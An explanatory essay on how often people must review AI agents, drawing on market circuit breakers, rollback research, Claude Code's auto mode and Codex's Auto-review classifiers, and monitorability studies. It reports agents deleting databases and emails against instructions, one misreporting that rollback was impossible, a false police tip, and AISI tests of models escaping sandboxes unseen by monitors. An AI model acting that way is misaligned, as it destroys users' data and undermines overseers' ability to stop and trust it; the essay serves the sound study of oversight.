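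Financial markets have long experience with automatic limits, because programs there trade much faster than people can review. On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The fall was closely linked to E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. According to the official findings quoted in *The Flash Crash*, one selling program sold about 35,000 of these contracts, worth $1.9 billion, between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. By then, the standing orders to buy had shrunk to less than 1 percent of their morning level.

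At 2:45:28, the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, according to CME Group, which runs the exchange. The drop triggered an automatic five-second pause. When trading resumed, the price rose by more than 40 points. The original program kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, but buyers had returned.

According to the official report, reprinted in *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), the pause gave traders time to reassess their strategies and algorithms time to reset. The timing fits that explanation, but a single event can't show what prices would have done without a pause. The pause also covered only one market. The Dow Jones average of leading shares fell to 9,872.57 at 2:47 p.m., 9.16 percent below the previous day's close. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that drop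 was too small to trigger the market-wide halt then in force.

A five-second pause can be enough when other traders and their programs are ready to step in. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a regulators' advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news. Nobody steps in to correct the database agent during a five-second pause, so the pause would have to last until a reviewer had made a decision. In effect, the agent would need approval only when it did something unusual.

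### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, had no automatic firm-wide cut-off. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened when Knight began using new trading code on August 1, 2012. A technician had failed to copy the code to one of eight servers. On that server, the signal meant to start the new code started an old function, which kept sending orders because it no longer tracked how many shares it had traded. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

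Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but nobody acted on them. Soon after the opening, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit wasn't connected to the system that sent the orders, and the monitoring screen neither displayed the limits nor raised automatic alerts. Knight also had no instructions for when to disconnect a faulty system, so orders kept going out while staff looked for the cause.

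By the end, Knight held unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion. They had grown by an average of $148 million a minute. At that pace, an automatic block at $2 million would have stopped the orders within about a second. Knight had limits for some trading groups, but like the twenty agents with separate buckets, those groups had no automatic limit on their combined total.

The SEC had already adopted a rule in November 2010 requiring brokers to block orders automatically if they exceed preset limits, including a limit for the whole firm. Brokers had to comply from July 2011, with some parts delayed until that November. The SEC found that Knight had broken this rule, which is evidence that requiring a limit has no effect until someone connects it to the system it is meant to stop.

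### Do circuit breakers work?

After the 2010 crash, US regulators and exchanges introduced circuit breakers for individual shares, which pause trading when a price moves too far too fast. The exchanges also revised the market-wide circuit breakers in 2012. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent from the previous close, and again at 13 percent, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later. At 20 percent, trading stops for the rest of the day.

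The 7 percent breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread:

| Date | Start of halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30 a.m. | −12% |
| March 18 | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

The working group concluded that the halts appeared to calm the market without doing harm. Its members came from the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator, with advisers from large trading and investment firms, so they were judging a system they ran or used. On three of the four days, the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt. Prices were falling in response to real news, which a pause can't change, so the lower closes don't mean the breaker failed. A pause should help more when the cause is a mistake that someone can fix before trading resumes.

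Breakers can also make things worse. In January 2016, China's stock exchanges introduced a breaker that paused trading after a 5 percent fall and closed the market after a 7 percent fall. It closed the market on two of its first four days, and the regulator then suspended it. Critics blame a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell as the market nears the threshold because they fear being unable to sell later. The US working group rejected a 5 percent trigger because of the industry's earlier experience with triggers that were too low.

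### Releasing changes in stages

Software companies often give a new version to a small share of users first, wait for faults to appear, and then extend it to more. Each wait has to be at least as long as faults take to appear. Otherwise, a faulty version can reach more users before anyone can tell that it is faulty.

Suppose a company gives the database agent a new rule for merging duplicates among 10,000 records. The agent could apply the rule to 100 records, then 1,000 more, then the rest, with a review after each stage. If the rule gets 3 percent of records wrong, the first stage has a 95 percent chance of containing an error. If the reviewer recognises the error then, the company has about 3 bad records to repair instead of 300. A fault that affects one record in 1,000 has only a 10 percent chance of appearing in the first stage and a 63 percent chance in the second.

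The agent needs only 17 minutes to change the first 100 records. But if the company learns of bad merges only when customers complain two weeks later, it has to wait two weeks before starting the next stage.

Knight had installed its new code in stages too, on a few servers at a time from July 27. But it had written the code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that didn't begin until August 1, so no server received the programme's orders before then, and all eight had their first real test that morning.

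Returning to an earlier version is safe only if that version still works. Knight then made things worse by trying to reverse the release. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started the old function on those servers as well.

### Holding changes back

A company can also let an agent work at full speed but delay the effects of its actions. Suppose each of the database agent's changes stays in a holding copy for 36 minutes before it goes live. Even if the agent makes a change just after one review, people will check it at the next review, and correct it if necessary, before it reaches the billing system.

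Every correct change also arrives 36 minutes late, and errors that the reviewer misses still go live. The company must decide what to do if nobody reviews the changes in time. Releasing them automatically leaves customers unprotected whenever the reviewer is away, while holding them until someone approves them creates a queue. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) calls the second option write staging. Write staging makes an otherwise irreversible change reversible until someone makes the draft live.

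The idea was already part of an early system for agents. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, argued that people find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check code before it runs, as a cook learns more by tasting a cake than by rereading the recipe. Their system relied on two protections:

- **Undo.** The system could ask a language model for an action that reverses the original one and test the pair in an isolated copy. For databases, it could instead leave a change unfinished until the user accepted it, which is slower but gives a firm guarantee.
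- **Damage confinement.** For actions nobody can undo, the system limited what the agent could reach. An agent might have permission to read emails but not to send them, for example.

Patil and colleagues presented a design but didn't measure how often its undo actions worked. *POLAR* (2026) describes two later systems that developed the same ideas. SagaLLM, from 2025, prepares a compensating action for each step in advance and runs these actions in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS keeps a list of the actions taken and reverses them if a measure of severity gets worse.

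Cordon combines all three protections. It makes changes to a copy of the files, blocks network access by default, and holds outgoing messages until it has checked the whole task. Checking the whole task can reveal problems that no single step shows, such as an agent reading a log that contains a password, summarising it, and sending the summary to colleagues.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks. An unprotected agent completed the harmful action in all 45. Defences modelled on existing products and methods prevented 14 and detected another 5 only afterwards, while Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers built the tasks around the kinds of risk Cordon is designed to catch, so the result doesn't show that it would stop every harmful action elsewhere.

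When the testers approved every held task, the average time rose 22.7 percent, from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds. The approvals took only about 12 seconds per task, so the delay would be far longer if requests had to wait in a busy reviewer's queue.

### How well does undo work?

Rewinding can help agents a lot when they know something has gone wrong. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) let agents return to an earlier point in a task, with their files and working memory restored and a note about what failed. On 82 long engineering tasks, the success rate of an agent built on GPT-5.4 rose from 62.2 to 87.8 percent. On another set of tasks, the gain was smaller, from 78.7 to 83.1 percent.

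Each part of the rewind mattered:

| What the agent restored | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it carried on) | 62.2% |
| Files and memory, with a note | 87.8% |
| Files and memory, without a note | 51.2% |
| Files only, with a note | 65.9% |
| Memory only, with a note | 43.9% |

An agent that rewound its memory but not its files did worse than one that never rewound. Its files still contained changes it no longer remembered making.

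In these tests, a checking program reported which requirement the agent had failed to meet. Some errors, such as a bad merge, produce no such signal, so an agent couldn't tell when to rewind. AgentRewind also can't undo network requests or anything else outside the agent's own folder.

Reports from people using recovery features in real runs are much less encouraging. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) examined 50 agent systems and found 128 such reports. Only 19 described a full recovery, while 54 described a partial one and 45 a failure. Rollback fully recovered the run in 1 of 15 reports, and resuming from a saved state did so in 1 of 27. Logs did best, with 7 full recoveries in 25 reports and no failures, because they let people work out what had happened and repair it themselves.

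These aren't failure rates, because for 98 of the 128 reports the only evidence from users was complaints on GitHub, where people seldom post to say that undo worked. Individual cases still show what undo can miss. One user of the coding agent Aider reversed a bad edit and also lost their own unsaved work. A user of Kilo Code found that its revert function undid the main agent's edits but not those of its helpers.

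Retrying a request can cause new errors if the agent doesn't know whether its first attempt worked. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated cases in which an outside service carried out a request but its confirmation got lost, so that an agent might charge a customer $1,200 a second time. Agents that simply retried duplicated the action in 53 percent of trials. Giving each request a unique label prevented duplicates on the three test services that recognised them, but most of the others still accepted repeats. The main tests used two small open models, though commercial models showed the same gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault.

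Restoring an agent's saved state carries a similar risk. Wang and colleagues describe tests on five agent frameworks in which restoring a checkpoint could make the agent pay twice or forward mail without permission. The system has to record which outside actions the agent has already taken so that it doesn't repeat them.

### What nobody can take back

Some actions have no true reverse, however good the software is:

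| Action | Best available repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Charging the wrong customer | Refund | Overdraft fees or missed payments |
| Sending a wrong message | Correction | The recipient may already have acted on it |
| Disclosing a private file | Request to delete it | The recipient may have read or copied it |
| Deleting data with no backup | Rebuilding from other records | Whatever nobody else recorded |

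Hapuarachchi found that none of the 38 agent systems in practical use could compensate for an agent's outside actions, such as by issuing a refund automatically. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that rollback is also rare in research. Only 27 of 435 works offered any kind of rollback, and even fewer could reverse outside effects.

A short delay can give reviewers time to stop some of these actions. A reviewer can cancel an email while it waits in an outbox for 36 minutes, but can't recall it once the recipient has read it. Confinement gives firmer protection, because an agent without access to a customer's private files can't disclose them, but the agent also can't do any work that needs those files.

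### The cost of slowing down

Companies use agents largely because they are fast, and a strict limit removes most of that advantage. At 0.83 changes a minute, the database agent would need 200 hours instead of 28 to clean 10,000 records.

Supporters of limits reply that only consequential actions need them. *Parallax* (2026) relies on saved copies to reverse local changes and recommends human approval for irreversible actions outside the system. *MemTX* (2026) blocks irreversible actions until the agent has settled the beliefs behind them, but lets it take reversible ones freely. Such a limit would barely affect many agents. The agent that renamed itself "Alex Turner" made only two outside changes in its run, so a cap of 0.83 a minute wouldn't have slowed it or prevented the misdirected message.

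Checking every action can also make agents less useful. When Zhuang and colleagues had a safety model do this, the GPT-5.4 agent completed markedly fewer tasks than it did without the checks. An agent using a smaller model completed about as many either way.

If 0.8 percent of the database agent's changes needed approval, it would ask for approval about three times an hour. If each answer took 12 minutes and the agent stopped completely while it waited, it would work 64 percent of the time. If it moved on to unrelated records instead, it would lose almost no working time.

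This reply depends on knowing which actions are consequential, and an action's name can be misleading. In one of Cordon's tests, a routine-looking helper command secretly changed a file that controls remote access to the computer. Some actions are also reversible only for a limited time. A wrong address can't be undone once the parcel ships, so a company that allows address changes without prior review has to hold the parcel until someone has reviewed them.

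## Can automated checks cover the time between human reviews?

A company can also let the agent run at full speed and have software check its actions between human reviews. People then review the agent less often, but they have to make sure the software is checking properly.

### A fast loop inside a slow one

Engineers have long combined fast and slow feedback in this way. Suppose steam in a surrounding jacket has to keep a chemical reactor at 80°C. If the steam pressure drops, the reactor's contents cool slowly, so a controller that measures only the contents reacts late. In cascade control, engineers add a second controller, the inner loop, which measures the jacket's temperature and adjusts the steam valve within seconds. The slower controller, now the outer loop, measures the contents and sets the jacket's target temperature.

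The inner loop has to be several times faster than the outer one, or the two interfere with each other. If the inner loop's thermometer reads 5 degrees too high, the loop keeps the jacket 5 degrees too cold. Only the outer loop can correct this, because it measures the contents directly.

For an AI agent, the inner loop can be a checker, which is a program or a second AI model that allows or blocks each action within seconds. People are the outer loop. They write the checker's rules and change them after looking at the results. The database agent's checker might allow a merge only if two records share a date of birth and an email address. A reviewer who finds that the agent has merged the records of twins who share a family email address can change the rule to require matching first names too.

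A list of blocked merges can't show what the checker missed, so reviewers also have to sample the merges it allowed.

An O'Reilly article on AI system design recommends a similar division, in which most actions run within limits people set in advance and only a few, such as those that affect outside systems, wait for approval. It warns that if every step needs approval, the system becomes too slow to use or teams quietly bypass the controls. The article includes no measurements, but two major coding agents now work roughly this way.

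### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's automated mode is called auto mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes how the software handles each action:

1. If the user or company has set a rule for the action, the software usually follows it by allowing the action, blocking it or asking the user.
2. It allows most actions that only read information, and most edits to files in the project folder. Sensitive files, such as the agent's own settings, are an exception.
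3. The classifier, a separate AI model, judges everything else before it runs.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task.

By default, the classifier blocks the agent from mass-deleting cloud storage, changing live production systems, sending sensitive data outside the company, or permanently destroying files that existed before the session. It also blocks some actions that would weaken other checks, such as merging code that no person has approved.

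Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the results of commands, which might contain hostile instructions. A separate filter screens those results.

The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If that answer is to block, the classifier reasons through the case before making a final decision. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 of its employees' real actions and on 52 "overeager" ones, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised:

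| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Because the test included only 52 examples, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. These figures are for an early version that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the default is now Sonnet 5. After later testing by the safety company Apollo Research, Anthropic reduced the miss rate on a set of artificial attacks from 12 to 7 percent.

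If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses until the user approves the blocked action. At a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent, twenty false alarms would take about 5,000 harmless actions, and three unrelated false alarms in a row would be extremely unlikely. Three blocks in a row therefore suggest that the agent is persisting with something risky or that the classifier lacks information about the company's systems. Anthropic says missing information is the usual cause.

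When a run has no user to ask, the action stays blocked but the agent keeps working. In the early version, the run ended instead. The change removed a point at which a person would have found out about repeated blocks.

People control the outer loop mostly through written rules. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains how a company can describe, in ordinary sentences, which code repositories, storage and services the classifier should treat as trusted. The company can also require human approval for particular actions or forbid them. An instruction typed only into the conversation, such as "don't push until I review", can disappear when the software condenses a long session, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that has to last.

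Some users make certain decisions themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who checks every action by hand when working on production systems. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. Anthropic published both accounts to promote the product, but they match its advice on high-stakes changes.

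Auto mode checks whether an action is dangerous or permitted, not whether it is correct. The database agent has permission to merge records, so a bad merge could look like ordinary work. Its company would need a separate check for bad merges, and auto mode's results don't show how well that check would work.

### Did auto mode reduce harm?

In the best evidence from real use, serious, unrequested harm occurred in 2.4 percent of auto mode sessions and 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, the score for deleting rows from a production database. Auto mode had a lower rate of harm at every severity level Anthropic tested.

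But the comparison covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. If those systems flag one mode more readily than the other, the percentages can differ even when the modes are equally safe. The figures in this example are invented:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
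| Sessions with serious harm, all flagged | 10 | 10 |
| Flagged sessions in total | 159 | 417 |
| Share of flagged sessions with serious harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |

Here both modes cause harm in one session per thousand, but the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode. The extra flags are plausible because Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode, and longer stretches of work give the safety systems more to flag. The bias could also run the other way and hide part of auto mode's advantage. Anthropic could settle this by publishing how many harmful sessions occur per thousand sessions, or per thousand actions, in each mode.

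If many users switch to manual approval for their riskiest work, as the engineer at Gusto does, manual sessions will contain more harm even if approval prompts help. Assigning the approval mode at random in an experiment would remove this problem.

Anthropic also paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test whether malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files could misdirect its agents. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. But only 0.09 percent succeeded on average when the same models ran with no permission checks, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance and provides little evidence of how well the classifier works. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

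### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks it can use. When it needs to go beyond those limits, it asks for approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI had a second AI agent answer these requests in place of the user.

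They illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Auto-review approved | 713 |
| Auto-review denied, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Auto-review denied, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, the user would have had to answer 720 requests instead of 3. The sandbox had removed most potential interruptions before a person or the second agent had to judge them. OpenAI's *Auto-review* therefore advises companies to adjust the sandbox if too many harmless actions need review, instead of having the reviewer keep approving them.

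The two companies made different choices:

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it judges | Most actions other than reading and editing project files | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| The agent's visible explanations | Left out | Included |
| Results of earlier commands | Left out | Included where relevant |
| When it gives up | 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
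| What happens then | The user has to decide | The agent's turn ends |

In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review denied 90.3 percent of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped the user's wishes. That rate can't be compared directly with the 83 percent that Anthropic's classifier caught, because Anthropic's cases came from real sessions. Auto-review also approved 99.1 percent of a sample of requests that users had approved, so it seldom interrupts people. Its denials in that sample aren't always false alarms, because users sometimes approve dangerous requests.

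Trajectory Labs tested Auto-review too. Hidden instructions succeeded in 19.03 percent of attempts when Codex had full access and in 5.83 percent with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70 percent. Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, paid for the test. OpenAI has since released a new version.

OpenAI doesn't present Auto-review as a security guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues found in testing that the reviewer could be wrong about what the user had authorised, and they say Auto-review isn't designed to protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

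### Reviewing when something happens

Auto mode returns a decision to the user after three blocks, so an event, rather than a schedule, triggers the review. Control engineers call this event-based sampling. *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 1999) compares it with periodic sampling for a randomly drifting quantity that a controller tries to keep at zero.

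The periodic controller measures and corrects the quantity at fixed intervals. The event-based controller waits until the quantity is a set distance from zero, then resets it. Suppose both make a correction every h minutes on average. In suitable units, the average squared distance from zero is

periodic: (3 + √3)/6 × h, or about 0.79h
event-based: h/6, or about 0.17h

The event-based controller does 4.7 times better than the periodic controller with the same number of corrections. Part of the gain comes from resetting the quantity instantly. If the periodic controller also resets it instantly, the advantage falls to a factor of 3, which comes entirely from better timing. The periodic controller makes some corrections when little is wrong and others too late.

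The advantage was greater for unstable systems, in which a deviation grows by itself, if the controller corrected them infrequently. This is encouraging for errors that multiply, such as bad merges. *Optimal sampling and performance comparison of periodic and event based impulse control* (2012) found a similar advantage for some more complex systems. Real systems also need a minimum time between events, and *Sporadic control of first-order linear stochastic systems* indicates that event-based control can still beat periodic control with that restriction. Human reviewers also need a minimum time between reviews, so that one fault doesn't trigger twenty of them.

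Event-based review requires constant monitoring of the agent, which an automated checker can help provide. For example, the checker could call a reviewer when the database agent merges records twice as fast as usual. But Åström and Bernhardsson assume that the controller measures the quantity exactly, whereas a checker can miss an error and so fail to trigger a review.

A company can therefore keep its half-hourly reviews and add extra ones that the checker triggers. Suppose the checker detects 80 percent of errors at once and a reviewer always responds immediately. Those errors last 6 minutes, and the other 20 percent still last 21 minutes on average, so the overall average falls from 21 minutes to 9. The worst case is still 36 minutes.

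### Sending people the doubtful cases

An agent can also help decide which of its results a person should see. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues at the AI company Scale AI (2026) tested this with medical records. They had 16 agent systems answer questions about 750 cases, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent stated how confident it was. Answers below a chosen confidence level went to a person, and the rest stood without review.

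The reliability of the whole arrangement is

share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × accuracy after review

Chatrath and colleagues used half the cases to choose a confidence level for each agent and the other half to test it. An agent passed if the data showed with 95 percent confidence that reliability was at least 76 percent. Two agents that were almost equally accurate alone needed quite different amounts of review:

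| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone, in the first half | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Share of answers sent to a person | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 85.6% | 82.8% |

Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence was a better guide to whether it was right. If the agents were as accurate in the second half as in the first, sending the same share of answers to a person at random would have resulted in about 78 percent reliability for Sonnet 5 and 80 percent for GPT-5.4. Choosing answers by confidence therefore added about 8 points for Sonnet 5 and 3 for GPT-5.4. With random selection, people would have had to review about three quarters of Sonnet 5's answers to reach 85.6 percent.

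No people reviewed these cases, so Chatrath and colleagues assumed that a reviewed answer would be right 90 percent of the time. Sonnet 5 would still pass if reviewers were right 68 percent of the time, but GPT-5.4 would need 81 percent. Those rates are demanding for people who have to find errors in an agent's work, though medical experts might reach them.

The comparison at a single target is also rough, because some agents report only a few confidence levels. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five, and none of the cut-offs met the target without sending every answer to a person.

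Even with Sonnet 5, about one in six accepted answers was wrong, and nobody would have reviewed them. An agent doesn't ask for help when it is confident in a wrong answer, so a company also has to check a random sample of confident answers.

### How much longer can people wait?

Suppose the database agent gets a checker that stops 89 percent of its errors, the same share of dangerous commands that auto mode's classifier blocked in the experiment with 1,053 testers. The remaining errors are then about nine times rarer. Under the square-root rule, the cheapest interval between human reviews becomes about three times longer:

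| Errors the checker stops | Average time between remaining errors | Cheapest review interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250 min | 50 min |
| 60% | 625 min | 79 min |
| 83% | 1,470 min | 121 min |
| 89% | 2,270 min | 151 min |
| 99% | 25,000 min | 500 min |

If an automated checker catches 89 percent of errors, the share of working time lost to reviews and spoiled work falls from 20 percent to under 7 percent, not counting the checker itself or its false alarms.

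But making errors rarer doesn't slow the spread of one that gets through. If the number of bad merges doubled every 10 minutes, a single bad merge would double 15 times in 151 minutes, producing over 30,000 if the database had enough records. So the 16-minute limit for a perfect reviewer still applies.

The checker would slow the spread only if it caught the later merges after missing the first. If it also stopped 89 percent of those, the doubling time would rise from 10 minutes to about 91, and the same reviewer could wait almost seven hours between reviews. But later bad merges usually resemble the one that caused them, so the checker may miss them too, and it is safer to assume an interval of 16 minutes.

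### Shared blind spots

Two checks provide much less protection if they miss the same errors. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, people refused 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5 percent of those it allowed. Commands hard for the classifier were apparently hard for people too.

An agent and its checker may have even more in common, especially if one company trained both. Claude models check Claude Code, and OpenAI's models check Codex. Because the checker has no task to finish, it is less likely to treat a limit as an obstacle. But giving it a separate job doesn't help if both models get the same fact wrong.

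Checking against independent evidence should help more. Wang and colleagues judged that three kinds of control would have addressed most of the failures they studied: independent judges that read the evidence agents had ignored, requirements fixed at the start of the task, and new checks of the agent's beliefs against its environment. For the database agent, a program could check each merge against past orders and delivery addresses. The program could also make mistakes, but probably for different reasons than the agent.

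Giving the checker more evidence also adds risk, because outside material can mislead it. Anthropic's classifier avoids this by excluding command results from its input, but it then can't detect when those results contradict the agent's claims.

### Monitoring the monitor

A good automated checker lets few errors through, which makes those errors hard for human reviewers to find. If one change in 1,500 is an error and the checker stops 89 percent of errors, about one change in 13,600 is an error that got through. A person who read one change every 10 seconds would take about 38 hours on average to come across one, and people are especially likely to miss errors that rare.

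Reading only the blocked changes would take less time but would be almost as tedious. If the checker also blocked 0.4 percent of correct changes, about seven out of eight blocks would be false alarms. A reviewer who releases false alarms all day could easily start releasing blocked changes without reading them, as users do with permission prompts.

Companies can avoid some of this work by planting errors for the checker, as they can for human reviewers. If the checker stops 178 of 200 bad merges planted in a test copy of the database, its catch rate for bad merges is 89 percent, give or take 4 points. Software doesn't tire, so a company can repeat the test every night. People still have to think of the errors to plant, and the test can't measure how the checker handles errors nobody thought of.

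### Models that are harder to monitor

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

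Monitors can read an agent's written reasoning for signs of trouble. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of AISI's figures. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

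AISI also asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16 percent of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

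The models in these tests were following instructions to misbehave, so the results don't show how often a checker would miss an unintentional mistake, such as a bad merge. They are more relevant to the safeguards meant to supplement the checker. Trębacz and colleagues say Auto-review needs other safeguards against a model that hides its intentions, including monitoring of its written reasoning, and AISI's results suggest that this monitoring is becoming less effective.

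A checker's catch rate can therefore go out of date when the agent changes, even if the checker stays the same. A company that gives the database agent a new model should return to its old review interval until it has tested the checker again. If the catch rate had fallen from 89 percent to 60 percent, and the agent made as many errors as before, the cheapest interval would be 79 minutes instead of 151.

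## How long did it take to notice and stop agents that went wrong?

The database agent's average of 21 minutes from error to correction is based on invented numbers. In the best-documented real incidents, agents took between nine seconds and many hours to do their damage, and people noticed anywhere from a few moments to more than six months later.

News reports often confuse when an error was detected with when it was disclosed, but a company can find an error in August and not disclose it until September. Every time in the table is measured from the harmful action. The last two rows give ranges calculated from the month of the incident.

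| Case | Damage | Detection | Stopping | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit database, July 2025 | Seconds, by the agent's account | Unknown | Nothing left to stop | Within days, by the user |
| OpenClaw inbox, February 2026 | Minutes, exact time unknown | Almost at once | Minutes, exact time unknown | Within days, by the owner |
| PocketOS database, April 2026 | 9 seconds | Unknown | Nothing left to stop | About a day, by the founder |
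| Medicare portal, June 2026 | About an hour at most | 54 days at most | Unknown | 83 days to the agency, 97 to the public |
| Philadelphia police tip, July 2026 | A single form | 72 days | Unknown | 81 days to the police, 83 to the public |
| Claude security test, April 2026 | Unknown | 12 to 16 weeks | Unknown | 13 to 17 weeks to the public |
| Claude security test, January 2026 | Unknown | 6 to 8 months | Unknown | 7 to 8 months to the public |

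### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had told it to change nothing. It then told him that a rollback couldn't bring the data back. He tried one anyway, and it worked. Lemkin described the events in posts on X as they happened.

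PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, lost its live database in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote the next day that an agent in the code editor Cursor had deleted the database and its attached backups in nine seconds with one command. The newest separate copy was three months old. Railway, which hosted the data, later recovered it.

More frequent review would probably not have stopped the agent in time in either case. If a person had checked PocketOS's agent every minute, there would have been a 15 percent chance of a check starting during the nine-second deletion, and the reviewer would still have needed time to read the command and react. With a check every half hour, the chance would have been 0.5 percent. A check after the deletion could only have told Crane sooner that the data was gone.

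Relying on an agent to report the damage it caused can also be risky. If Lemkin had believed the agent when it said a rollback would not work, he would have treated a repairable error as permanent.

### An owner who was watching

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had an agent called OpenClaw sort her email. She had told it to suggest what to delete and wait for her approval, but it began deleting messages without asking. Yue saw this happening and sent instructions from her phone telling it to stop, but the agent carried on until she ran to the computer hosting it and shut the agent down.

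The wait for a review (w in the exposure formula) was almost zero because Yue was already looking. All the damage happened during the correction delay (L), so more frequent reviews couldn't have helped. Yue knew at once what she had to stop, whereas the staff at Knight Capital spent much of 45 minutes searching for a cause.

If such an agent deletes one email a second and its owner needs two minutes to reach the computer, it deletes 120 emails in that time. A stop button on the phone that works within 10 seconds would cut the loss to 10 emails, and a cap of six deletions a minute would cut it to about 12 even if the owner still needed two minutes. This is the only fast case in which a rate limit would have made much difference, because the agent did its damage through many small actions.

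Yue's instruction was in effect an approval gate, but it existed only in the conversation. By her account, the agent lost the instruction when it condensed a long session to save space. The instruction had worked on a small test inbox, where the agent didn't need to condense anything. Lemkin's ban on changes was also only text the agent had read. Both cases support Anthropic's advice to put any lasting restriction in a fixed rule instead.

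### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a real unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked the model to invent tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended action. It describes the real-world effect of the cases found so far as minimal.

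The agent submitted the false tip to police in a single form, so a reviewer reading its log afterwards could not have prevented the submission but could have withdrawn the tip the next morning. Instead, the tip stayed in police records for months. Anthropic found it in its test logs on September 28, according to the local television station 6abc, as cited in Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told police on October 7, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), and police then confirmed that their system had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

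A spam filter probably prevented more harm than any review did. If a detective had read the tip in July and followed it up, the 72 days before anyone at Anthropic noticed would have mattered far more. The police department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

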